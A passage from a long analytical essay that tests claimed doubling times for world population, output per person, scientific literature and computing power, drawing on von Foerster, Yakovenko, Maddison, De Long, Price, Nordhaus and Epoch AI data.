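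| Period | Growth | Singularity if the pattern had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Nearly exponential, doubling about every 1,940 years | Too far off to notice |
| 3000 BCE–1700 | Gradually accelerating | 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Hyperbolic | 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slower than the hyperbola | None |

One equation covers everything up to 1700:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Here T is 2,800 years, the value used in the fit (the paper's abstract gives 2,080). The first term dominates while population is small, so growth is close to exponential. As population rises, the second term becomes dominant and growth becomes hyperbolic. The two terms are equal at 0.39 billion people, which the fitted curve reaches in 1191.

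In Yakovenko's fit, the constants in the population equation change around 1693. C falls from 10.9 × 10¹¹ to 2.63 × 10¹¹, so a population of the same size adds about four times as many people a year. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to the increase in population between 1700 and 2000. This is weak evidence for his explanation, because more people burn more fuel. Carbon dioxide and population would rise together even if something else, such as better farming or medicine, had caused the population growth.

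Yakovenko describes the slowdown since 2000 by replacing the time left to the singularity, t₀ − t, with √((t₀ − t)² + τ²). The new expression never reaches zero, so population never becomes infinite. With τ = 32 years, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

That forecast is already failing. DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion is above the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion, four years before the predicted peak. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but at current growth rates those would also have passed the maximum around the end of 2025. His curve fits the growth rates worse than the totals. It implies growth of about 0.4% in 2026, half the actual rate, and puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, some thirty years too late.

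The steep decline after 2030 comes from the symmetry of the formula, not from data on births or deaths. Another formula, by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, modifies the same hyperbola so that it rises to a plateau and never falls, but Yakovenko rejects it because it fits recent data badly. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two after 2030, but the UN's central projection puts the peak more than five decades after 2030.

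### Why a close fit gave no warning

Von Foerster and colleagues thought history supported their equation. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko's results contradict this for the earlier rulers. Someone extrapolating from his data in 1690 would have predicted a date of about 3130.

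Part of the difference comes from the oldest estimates. The 1960 curve gives about 95 million people in the year 1, half the 190 million on Yakovenko's curve and well below the range in the Census Bureau's compilation. If more people were alive in the year 1, growth before 1700 was slower, and one hyperbola no longer fits all two thousand years. The close fit in 1960 therefore depended partly on which historical estimates the authors found. It also hid a change in the growth process around 1700. A second change, in the 1960s, made the forecast fail.

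Writers still disagree about how much blame the authors deserve. *Science*, which published the original article, marked the anniversary with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall credits the equation as a modelling innovation and covers both its early successes and its eventual failure. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the article with him, objects that Birchenall takes a tongue-in-cheek article too literally. He says its larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

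The article supports Rocha on the first point, since its last section is about how people might stop the growth. Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families, which is true of the equation but not of the article. Rocha's larger point is harder to find in the text. Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and they saw no sign that birth rates were about to fall. They thought people would have to design a control mechanism, but fertility fell mostly through the separate decisions of millions of families.

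The failure matters for forecasting whatever the authors intended, because other researchers have since fitted similar curves to world product. Data up to 1958 could show that growth had sped up as population rose, but not that this would continue. Population totals were also slow to reveal a change in trend, because they add up all past growth. By 1985 the curve implied growth of 2.4% a year, while actual growth had fallen from its peak to about 1.8%. The change was visible even earlier in births per woman, which had been falling since the 1960s.

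## Per-capita consumption and world output

In Hanson's figures, population growth accounts for only a third of the growth in total consumption, and the rest comes from consumption per person, which doubled every 35 years. Consumption per person is harder to measure than population because it requires adding up goods and services, such as rice, haircuts and telephones, whose prices differ between countries and change every year.

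### Consumption, income and output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value that a country's production adds in a year. In a chapter for the OECD, the economic historians Bolt and van Zanden describe three ways to measure it. Statisticians can add up everyone's income, all spending on finished goods and services, or each industry's output minus the inputs it bought from others. A country's output can differ from its residents' income because some wages and profits cross borders. For the whole world those flows cancel, so output per person equals income per person.

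Consumption grows at the same rate as output only if its share of output stays constant, because output also includes investment. Suppose output per person grows at 2% a year, but consumption's share falls from 60% to 55% over 35 years. Consumption per person then grows at 1.7% a year, a rate at which it takes 40 years to double.

Hanson's singularity argument concerns consumption per person, although his model assumes that consumption and capital grow together while people save a steady share of their income. His work on growth modes uses world product. Davidson uses world product too, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses it, but without De Long's adjustment for new goods, which Hanson includes. The long historical series all measure output, so the checks below on the 35-year figure use output per person.

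### Adjusting for prices

Spending rises when prices rise, even if people buy the same amount, so statisticians value every year's output at the prices of one base year. If spending grows by 5% and prices by 3%, real output has grown by about 1.9%.

Market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because rent, haircuts and bus rides are cheap there and foreigners cannot import them. Purchasing-power conversion uses the rate at which two currencies buy the same goods. The result is in international dollars. One international dollar buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in the base year (Our World in Data, *Global average GDP per capita over the long run*, 2025).

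### National accounts and the Maddison series

Official agencies have produced national accounts for most of the world only since about 1950. For earlier dates, historians estimate output from tax records, censuses, trade figures, wages and prices. Where they lack production records, they may use wages and food prices to estimate how much food people bought, then work out farm output from that.

The Maddison Project, named after the economist Angus Maddison, combines studies of countries' past output per person. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) covers 169 countries up to 2022. Maddison compared countries' output per person in 1990, using purchasing-power rates, and then extended each country's figure backwards and forwards at its own growth rate. This method uses 1990 relative prices for every year, however different they were in 1820.

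Bolt and van Zanden found that using a more recent base year made the historical figures worse. They collected studies that directly compare two countries in a single past year, such as Britain and Germany in 1913. Series based on 1990 prices accounted for 65% of the variation in these comparisons, while series based on 2011 prices accounted for about 57%. In the 2011-price series, Iraq was also the richest country in the world in 1820, probably because oil was very expensive in 2011. Bolt and van Zanden therefore kept the 1990 base for earlier periods and adjusted growth between 1990 and 2011 so that each country reached its 2011 level.

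The early figures are still weak. Bolt and van Zanden rate no region's 1820 estimate above the third of four grades, and their 19th-century figures for sub-Saharan Africa rest on South Africa alone. Maddison's own series goes back to the year 1 and puts the living standard of Romans in Italy at that time roughly level with that of Malawi or Madagascar today. Asterisk's *GDP* questions who could have collected the data for such an estimate.

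Our World in Data joins these sources into one series. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards, using the Maddison Project's growth rates to 1820 and Maddison's older growth rates before that. Using growth rates avoids a false jump in the level where two sources meet. The version in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* (2026) reaches 2025.

### How De Long estimated output before 1820

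De Long used population growth to estimate output per person for dates long before anyone recorded output. He cheerfully described this method as a way to "make data up out of thin air" when he reprinted the work in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). He had noticed that from the early 19th century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when output per person was higher. In his fitted line, each extra percentage point of annual population growth goes with $1,165 more output per person, in 1990 dollars. With almost no population growth, his unadjusted figure is about $340.

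De Long calculated early world product by multiplying population by an estimate of output per person that he also derived from population. In his unadjusted series, population grows 106-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, while output per person rises by about half. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for 92% of the growth in world product, and De Long inferred the other 8% from population growth. The series also shows output per person falling by a third between 1000 and 1300, and the evidence for this fall is that world population stopped growing around 1200. If a curve fits the population figures, its fit to early world product is therefore not independent evidence for it.

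The method also extrapolates far beyond the growth rates it was fitted to. Population grew by about 0.4% a year or more throughout the period De Long used for his fit, but by his calculation it averaged only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Some cases also contradict the rule. Bolt and van Zanden report that output per person in Latin America rose from the 16th century mainly because the population collapsed, whereas De Long's rule would imply a fall. They also cite two independent teams who found that Chinese output per person fell by about a third in the 18th century. De Long's unadjusted world figure rises by 19% over the same century, even though China held a large share of the world's people.

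Skeletons provide a better check on the general standard of living. De Long notes that men in preindustrial societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today, and that heights show no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. These heights are evidence that living standards were low and roughly flat, but they can't confirm the rises and falls in his table. He also published a version that holds output per person constant before 1500. In that version, world product doubles about every 1,130 years between the year 1 and 1500, compared with every 900 years in his preferred series.

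Using Maddison's early estimates instead does not fully solve the problem. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500. De Long took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, who used the same atlas.

### Growth by period

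Bolt and van Zanden estimate that average world GDP per person rose from $1,174 in 1820 to $14,700 in 2016, in 2011 dollars. The growth rates below are calculated from their table.

| Period | Growth of output per person (% a year) | Doubling time (years) | Hanson's growth rate for a date in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1850 | 0.1 | 490 | 0.8% (1825) |
| 1850–1870 | 1.0 | 69 | – |
| 1870–1900 | 1.3 | 53 | – |
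| 1900–1950 | 0.8 | 83 | 1.3% (1905) |
| 1950–1970 | 2.9 | 24 | – |
| 1970–1990 | 1.6 | 43 | – |
| 1990–2016 | 2.3 | 31 | 2.0% (1995) |

Hanson's figure for 1995 is about right. His 1.3% for 1905 matches growth in the last three decades of the 19th century, but growth from 1900 to 1920, which included the First World War, was only 0.07% a year.

Hanson's estimate of 0.8% for 1825 looks much too high for the world as a whole. He used data from two countries for 1750, seven for 1825, 29 for 1905 and over 100 for 1995. The seven were probably countries that industrialised early. In Bolt and van Zanden's data, output per person from 1820 to 1850 grew by 0.9% a year in Britain and 1.0% a year in the United States, but fell by a total of 17% in East Asia. Hanson's estimate of zero for 1750 is plausible, though two countries are weak evidence about the world. *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth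 and Development Centre, 2024) likewise describes only pockets of growth before 1820.

Growth has not risen steadily since then either. It was fastest from 1950 to 1970, when many countries were catching up with the United States, and slowed once Western Europe had largely caught up.

These rates describe the growth of average output, which depends heavily on growth in rich countries. Bolt and van Zanden also average countries' growth rates weighted by population, which comes closer to the experience of a typical person. For 2000 to 2010, this raises the growth rate from 2.9% to 4.2% a year and shortens the doubling time from 24 years to 17, because China and India grew quickly.

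### Doubling times today

World output per person rose from just over $11,000 in 1994 to around $21,000 in 2024, at 2021 prices, according to Our World in Data's *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady*. At that rate, output per person doubles in about 33 years. The financial crisis of 2008–09 and the 2020 pandemic were the only large interruptions.

Forecasts for 2026 disagree. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that in October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected total world output to grow by 3.1%. The World Bank's forecast in June was 2.5%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*. Timing explains little of the gap, since the IMF's forecast in April was also 3.1%. The main reason is that the World Bank weights countries by output at market exchange rates, while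 the IMF's headline figure uses purchasing-power rates, which give more weight to fast-growing countries such as India. (The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts its forecast at market rates in a separate table.)

The country forecasts below come from Hou Xintong (2026), *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, a Chinese report on the IMF's October figures. Growth in output per person is total output growth minus population growth, which is 0.84% for the world and assumed to be 0.5% for the United States and 0.9% for India. The last column uses Bolt and van Zanden's data.

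| | Growth of total output, 2026 | Growth per person, 2026 | Doubling time per person at that rate | Doubling time per person, 1990–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World (IMF) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 31 years | 31 years |
| World (World Bank) | 2.5% | 1.6% | 42 years | – |
| United States | 2.3% | 1.8% | 39 years | 50 years |
| India | 7.0% | 6.0% | 12 years | 17 years |

One year's growth is a poor basis for a doubling time. The IMF puts world growth in 2025 at 3.5%, which would shorten the first doubling time from 31 years to 27. The result also depends on the start date. If the American period began in 2000 instead of 1990, the doubling time would be 77 years, because the financial crisis would affect the average more over a shorter period.

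### New goods and the price of light

All these growth rates depend on price indexes, which work well for goods that stay much the same, such as bread, but badly for goods that change. Nordhaus's best-known example is light. People buy candles, lamp oil, bulbs and electricity to get light, which is measured in lumens. In a history of lighting published in 1997, Nordhaus estimated the price of the light itself and found that it had become vastly cheaper since 1800, while conventional indexes, based on the prices of lamps and fuels, showed lighting becoming more expensive.

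The switch from filament bulbs to LEDs shows how this can happen. A 60-watt filament bulb and a 9-watt LED both give about 800 lumens. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand hours of light costs $9.00 with the filament bulb and $1.35 with the LED. The running cost of light falls by 85%, but an index that follows the price of electricity records no change. A household that switches spends 85% less on electricity for lighting, and the statistics record this as an 85% drop in consumption, although the household has as much light as before.

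If that switch takes 20 years, the index overstates price growth for lighting by about 9.5 percentage points a year. If lighting makes up 1% of consumer spending, this error lowers measured overall growth by only about 0.1 points a year. An overall bias of one point would require errors this large in about a tenth of consumer spending, or smaller errors across much more of it.

Goods with no earlier version are even harder to compare, because they have no old price. De Long remarked that he would be extremely unhappy with his current income if he could spend it only on things that existed in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods available. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800. If the old goods make up a quarter of spending, variety has grown fourfold,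 hence his fourfold adjustment.

The answer depends heavily on the rough share of spending that goes to new goods. Over two centuries, a fourfold adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. The addition would be about 0.35 points if new goods took half of spending (a factor of two) and 1.15 points if they took 90% (a factor of ten). With De Long's fourfold adjustment, output per person doubled about every 39 years between 1800 and 2000, compared with every 65 years in his unadjusted series.

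Other errors can make growth look faster than it is. When a family starts paying for childcare that a grandparent used to provide, measured output rises by the full price, even if the child receives the same care. Output also appears to grow when better record-keeping captures activity that earlier statisticians missed.

A 35-year doubling time corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 1.98%. If official figures understate growth by one percentage point, the true rate is 2.98% and the doubling time is 23 years. If they overstate it by one point, the true rate is 0.98% and the doubling time is 71 years. The same error in the growth rate shortens the doubling time by 12 years in one direction and lengthens it by 36 in the other. (A constant bias would not hide an acceleration, which would require the bias to grow.)

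### Does the 35-year figure still hold?

A doubling time of 35 years roughly fits recent world growth. At average growth rates, output per person doubled about every 31 years from 1950 to 2016 and about every 33 years from 1994 to 2024. If consumption's share of output stayed roughly steady, consumption per person grew at a similar pace. But 35 years is too short for the last two centuries as a whole. The Groningen centre calculates that output per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, a 13.7-fold increase that implies a doubling time of 53 years. Growth before 1820 was slower still. The long-run doubling time comes close to 35 years only with a large allowance for new goods, such as De Long's.

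World output now doubles in just under 24 years, with output per person doubling every 33 years and population growing at 0.84% a year. This is close to the 23.3 years that Hanson's figures imply, because slightly faster growth per person has almost made up for slower population growth. To double every two years, the economy would still have to grow about twelve times as fast, or about nine times as fast if the official figures understate growth by one percentage point a year.

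## Scientific output

Hanson took his 15-year doubling time for scientific progress from Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science who counted journals, papers and scientists in the 1950s and 1960s. Hanson suspected that science might drive the industrial growth mode, and he listed several of Price's doubling times when he wrote about growth modes. Scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, "important" discoveries every 20 years and American engineers every 10. Over a century, those rates would multiply journals about 100-fold, important discoveries 32-fold and engineers about 1,000-fold. The estimated rate of progress therefore depends on the indicator, and of these three only the count of discoveries comes close to measuring progress.

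### What Price counted

Price's journal count included every scientific journal ever founded, even those that had closed. He put the total at about 60,000 by 1950 and expected about a million by 2000. In the mid-2000s, publishers were producing about 24,000 peer-reviewed journals. A slowdown also takes time to show up in a running total like Price's, as it did in the population totals of the 1980s.

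His summaries also disagree slightly with each other. In 1965 he wrote that science grows by about 7% a year, doubles every 10 to 15 years and grows tenfold every half century. Growth of 7% a year means doubling in about ten years and a 29-fold increase in fifty, whereas a tenfold increase in fifty years requires only 4.7% a year, or doubling about every 15 years. National Academies' *A Space Physics Paradox* (1994) gives his range as 10 to 20 years for staff numbers and publications together.

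If the literature doubles every 15 years, 88% of everything ever published dates from the last 45 years, about the length of a career. The New York Review of Books pointed out that a constant doubling time makes this true in every generation. In *Big Science*, Wang and Barabási (2021) use a 12-year doubling time and estimate that 80% to 90% of all scientists who have ever lived are alive now.

Price called the doubling a "fundamental law" (Pendlebury, *Science's Go-Go Growth*), but he knew that it could not last and expected growth to level off. Sixty years later, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* that he was wrong about the levelling off. He was presumably right that it must come eventually, because the number of scientists cannot exceed the population.

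### Later counts

In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted the 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in Web of Science, a large commercial database. Annual output grew by 3.0% a year, doubling every 23.7 years. To reach further back, they also sorted the 756 million references in those publications by the year of the cited work. They then used segmented regression, which fits connected straight lines to the logarithm of the yearly counts and estimates both their slopes and the dates where they join. Cited references doubled every 156 years until about 1753, every 30 years until about 1926 and every 8.9 years until about 2000. The two methods therefore gave different doubling times, 23.7 and 8.9 years, for overlapping periods.

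Other databases widen the spread.

| Count | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Abstracts, all records | 1945–1974 | 8.4% | 8.6 |
| Chemical Abstracts, all records | 1974–1990 | 1.7% | 40 |
| Chemical Abstracts, all records | 1990–2007 | 4.1% | 17 |
| Compendex (engineering) | 1997–2006 | 13.5% | 5.5 |
| PubMed (medicine) | 1997–2006 | 5.6% | 13 |
| Science Citation Index | 1997–2006 | 2.7% | 26 |
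| Web of Science publications (Bornmann and Mutz) | 1980–2012 | 3.0% | 23.7 |
| Web of Science cited references (Bornmann and Mutz) | 1926–2000 | 8.1% | 8.9 |
| Four large databases combined, running total | 1670–2018 | 4.1% | 17.3 |
| Four large databases combined, running total | 1952–2018 | 5.1% | 14.0 |

Chemical Abstracts, which indexes the chemistry literature, grew at very different rates between 1907 and 2007. Its doubling time over the whole period was 16 years, close to Price's, but someone measuring its growth from 1974 to 1990 would have concluded that chemistry had nearly stopped growing.

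The last two rows give the best available estimates for science as a whole. They combine data from Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic, so they depend less on any one company's indexing choices. A segmented fit to the combined data gives a doubling time of 24.5 years until about 1809, just under 13 years from 1815 to the early 1880s, 18.7 years from then until 1952, and 14.0 years since. The full-period figure of 17.3 years is longer than the recent one because it includes the slow phases. The early rates are less certain because only Dimensions reaches back to the 17th century, and the statistical model filled in the early values for the other three databases.

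Milojević, writing for the OECD, finds a similar recent pace in Web of Science alone, with a doubling time of nine years just after the Second World War and 15 years since the mid-1970s. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with the 23.7 years that Bornmann and Mutz got from Web of Science. Part of the reason may be that Web of Science consists of separate indexes and its owner has kept adding more, so two analysts can easily count different sets of indexes.

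### How databases and references distort the counts

The Science Citation Index, the oldest part of Web of Science, grew more slowly from 1997 to 2006 than the specialised databases in the table. Its coverage was especially thin in computer science and engineering, where researchers publish much of their work in conference proceedings. Thomson Reuters, which owned the index at the time, objected to this comparison. In a mailing-list exchange preserved by Henderson (2010), in *Thomson Reuters response to Larsen & von Ins (in press)*, the company's James Testa replied that the index is intentionally a small collection of high-impact and regional journals, and that a larger version and a separate conference index cover the rest. This is a fair defence of the product, but an index kept small on purpose can miss growth in science and so is a poor way to measure it.

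The opposite error occurs when a database adds journals that already existed. Bornmann and Mutz cite a calculation that the number of articles in Web of Science grew by 34% between 2000 and 2008, but only 17% after removing the effect of broader coverage. This correction lengthens the doubling time from 19 years to 35.

Cited references avoid some of these problems, because a paper can cite work that no database lists. But *Change of perspective* notes that they cover only work that somebody has cited, and they overstate growth because scientists cite papers less as they age. The number of references to a given year is the number of publications from that year times the average number of citations each still receives, so the continuous growth rates add. Bornmann and Mutz checked their result using only papers published in 2012, and found that references grew at a continuous rate of 8.8% a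 year for cited years from 1942 to 2010. If publications grew by 5.0%, as the four combined databases suggest, the decline in citations with age accounts for the other 3.8 points. Citations per paper would then halve with every 18 years of age, which seems plausible.

Longer reference lists are a less likely explanation. *Literary runaway* documents that the average research article cited a growing number of works between 1980 and 2019. This trend would bias a count pooled over many citing years towards recent literature, but it cannot explain the growth in references taken only from papers published in 2012, since those papers all come from the same year.

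The error reverses for recent papers, which have had little time to collect citations. The fitted line therefore falls by 20% a year after 2000, but this decline is not evidence of a collapse of science.

### Effort, papers and progress

Science uses researchers and money to produce papers and patents. Scientific progress is what those papers and patents add to people's knowledge or abilities, and it may grow at a different rate from funding or the number of researchers, papers or patents.

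According to *Towards a Science of Science* (1966), American spending on research and development had risen by 13% a year for 13 years, doubling every 5.6 years, and would reach 3.2% of national product in 1965. If that growth had continued while the economy grew by 6% a year, research would have absorbed the entire national product by about 2019. The research workforce has grown more slowly. In a group of six countries, it grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 1995, a doubling time of 22 years.

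Between 1990 and 2007, patents in Chemical Abstracts grew with a doubling time of 12 years, and journal articles with a doubling time of 20 years. Companies patent for legal and commercial reasons as well as scientific ones, so the faster growth of patents is weak evidence of faster invention.

The number of papers has grown mostly because there are more scientists. Between 1954 and 1998 the average number of authors on a paper rose from about 1.8 to 3.7, which lengthened scientists' publication lists. But the number of papers divided by the number of distinct authors fell from 1 to 0.8.

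Progress itself is much harder to count. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* looks at Nobel prizes and finds that work from the 1980s does not stand out against work from the previous four decades, although scientists published many more papers in the 1980s. Delays in awarding prizes might explain this, though committees can act quickly when they think a discovery is important enough. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for gene editing, less than a decade after the main discoveries. Because the number of prizes each year is fixed, they can only show which decades' work the judges preferred, not whether the amount of progress doubled.

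Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb took a more direct approach in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined

research productivity = growth rate of a technology / research effort,

where research effort is spending on research divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Their most striking case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady continuous growth rate of 35% a year, but the effort behind it rose 18-fold. If the effort in 1971 counts as one unit, each unit produced 35 percentage points of growth in 1971 and only 1.9 points in 2014. Research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

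They also found declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine. For the American economy, they calculated that research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. This is close to the 14-year doubling time of the world's scientific literature since 1952. Science can evidently grow at that pace for decades without the economy accelerating.

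The main reply is that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each doubling of the transistor count adds more transistors than all the earlier doublings together. Over those 43 years, the number added each year rose about three million-fold, so chip research became about 165,000 times more productive when measured by transistors added per unit of research effort. In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon similarly argues that, across whole economies, new ideas add roughly constant amounts to productivity and do not multiply it.

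The reply has force against the claim that researchers are getting worse at their jobs, or that nature is running out of discoveries. It does much less to rescue a forecast of fast growth. If ideas add constant amounts, then a constant research effort yields a falling percentage growth rate, which is also what Bloom and his co-authors would predict. Either way, steady exponential growth needs a research effort that keeps growing, and faster growth needs one that grows faster than it has. (Whether AI could supply that effort is a question for growth models.)

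### What AI does to the count

AI tools make papers quicker to write, which can increase the number of papers even if the research doesn't improve. Kusumegi (2025) gathered preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, from three repositories for January 2018 to June 2024. Authors who began drafting with language models then produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Some may have been about to publish more anyway, so the causal effect could be smaller.

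Even a one-off gain like this can badly distort a doubling time. Suppose AI raises every researcher's output of papers by 50% over three years, and the literature would otherwise have doubled every 14 years. During those three years the number of papers grows by about 20% a year, which would double it in 3.8 years. Once everyone uses the tools, growth drops back to its old rate. A forecaster who fitted a line to the three years would mistake a one-time increase in writing speed for explosive growth in science.

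*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analyses papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. The annual number of papers has grown fastest in the AI category, where more and more of them are about language models. Output per author has risen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but mostly because groups of co-authors have grown. Papers do not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and errors in mathematical theorems have not become rarer.

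Authors often don't disclose their use of AI, so it is hard to count the papers that involve it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports on a search of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which 76 disclosed an AI writing tool. That was about one in 40 of the papers suspected of using one. Estimates based on the text of papers are far higher. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) refers to papers published the previous December and archived in PubMed. Those signs could mean only that AI polished a paragraph, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how much research AI did.

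Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The share acknowledging AI use doubled about every six weeks. This growth must soon slow, because two more doublings would take the share to 100%. Some of the increase may reflect mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose AI use, rather than using it more. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge using language models.

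In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots in a pattern can lie exactly the same distance apart, and conjectured that a regular grid is the best arrangement. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model refuted this in May 2026, using advanced number theory to find less symmetric patterns with many more such pairs. On August 1 OpenAI announced results on ten more problems, three of them also from Erdős.

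A publication count gives the refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture the same weight as a routine paper with an AI-polished introduction. AI could therefore make the count grow much faster than scientific progress, by making papers easier to write, or more slowly, if a few papers settle questions that would have occupied a field for decades. Both seem to be happening, and one cannot tell from the count which effect is larger. The assumption that the mix of trivial and important papers changes slowly was already somewhat doubtful before 2022, and it is now very hard to defend.

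### Which doubling time to use

The best doubling time for the volume of scientific literature is 14 years, and Hanson's 15 is close enough. The 14-year figure suits questions that depend on volume, such as how many reviewers journals will need or how much a newcomer to a field has to read. The fit should end by 2022, with later years reported separately until the effect of AI on writing has settled. A doubling time of 17 years is better for comparisons across several centuries.

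A growth model that includes research should use research effort as its input, measured by the number of researchers or by spending adjusted for wages, along with an estimate of research productivity for the technology being modelled. The number of papers is a poor substitute for either. Almost the only doubling time available for discoveries is Price's 20 years, which relies on someone's judgement before 1963 about which discoveries were important.

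A growth model should not use any of these figures as its rate of technological progress. The number of journals doubled every 15 years, which is more than twice as fast as output per person grew.

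## Computing power and the spending behind it

Hanson's two-year doubling time for computing power described how quickly computation was getting cheaper. Current doubling times for "computing power" range from five months to two years because the phrase covers at least six quantities. Two of them, transistors per chip and the cost of an operation, measure how good the technology is. The others also grow when companies spend more money, and spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

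### From hand calculation to microchips

The best-known series is the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that it was doubling every year. According to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, he revised the doubling time to two years in 1975, which matches what Bloom and his co-authors found for 1971 to 2014. But transistor counts don't account for price, and a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't necessarily do twice as much work.

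Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured the cost of computation. He gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus to the computers of 2006. His unit of computer power is that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. For later machines he used standard tests, which grew from simple addition to suites of programs. His costs include buying and running the machine.

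The trend broke in about 1944. Before the 20th century, machines had improved on hand calculation by only around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. After the break, the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell at these rates:

| Period | Fall in cost (continuous rate per year) | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
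| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in the middle of the series. He summarises the series with rates of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that, so costs halved every 1.9 years in the first period and every 13 months in the second. Hanson's figure of two years fits the first period well, but costs were falling almost twice as fast when he wrote.

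Nordhaus's 2017 paper puts the average fall in cost at 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. If this is again a continuous rate, the cost halved every 1.3 years, whereas an ordinary annual fall of 53% would halve it every 11 months. The continuous reading is more plausible because the typical costs in his earlier article imply a fall of about 44% a year between the 1940s and the early 2000s. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Coyle and Hampton find that the cost kept falling quickly after that, but more slowly from the mid-2010s.

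*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated the combined speed of all existing general-purpose computers, which can't be inferred from falling costs alone. It grew by 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, doubling every 18 months, and reached 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. Two-way telecommunication capacity grew by 28% a year, doubling every 2.8 years, and stored information grew by 23% a year, doubling every 3.3 years. The enthusiasts whom Hanson answered had pointed to bandwidth as well as computing speed, but on these figures bandwidth grew about half as fast.

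Subtracting Nordhaus's cost series from Hilbert and López's doesn't show how fast spending grew, because the two series measure computation differently. Hilbert and López counted instructions on every machine in use, while Nordhaus scored selected machines on a changing set of tasks. The subtraction would imply that spending fell by about 17% a year, which is absurd for the decades in which personal computers spread around the world.

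### Four measures of AI computing

Epoch AI publishes data series on AI chips, most of them measured in H100-equivalents. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates sales of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei using company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, then weights each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100.

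Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the level a year earlier. Only about 16 million of these were running at that point if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter still doubles every nine months. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but that slowdown may already be over. The data ended in July, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by then. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Rubin was "off to an explosive start" (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges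 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter to the third. It sold about 65% more chips, and each was about 20% more powerful.

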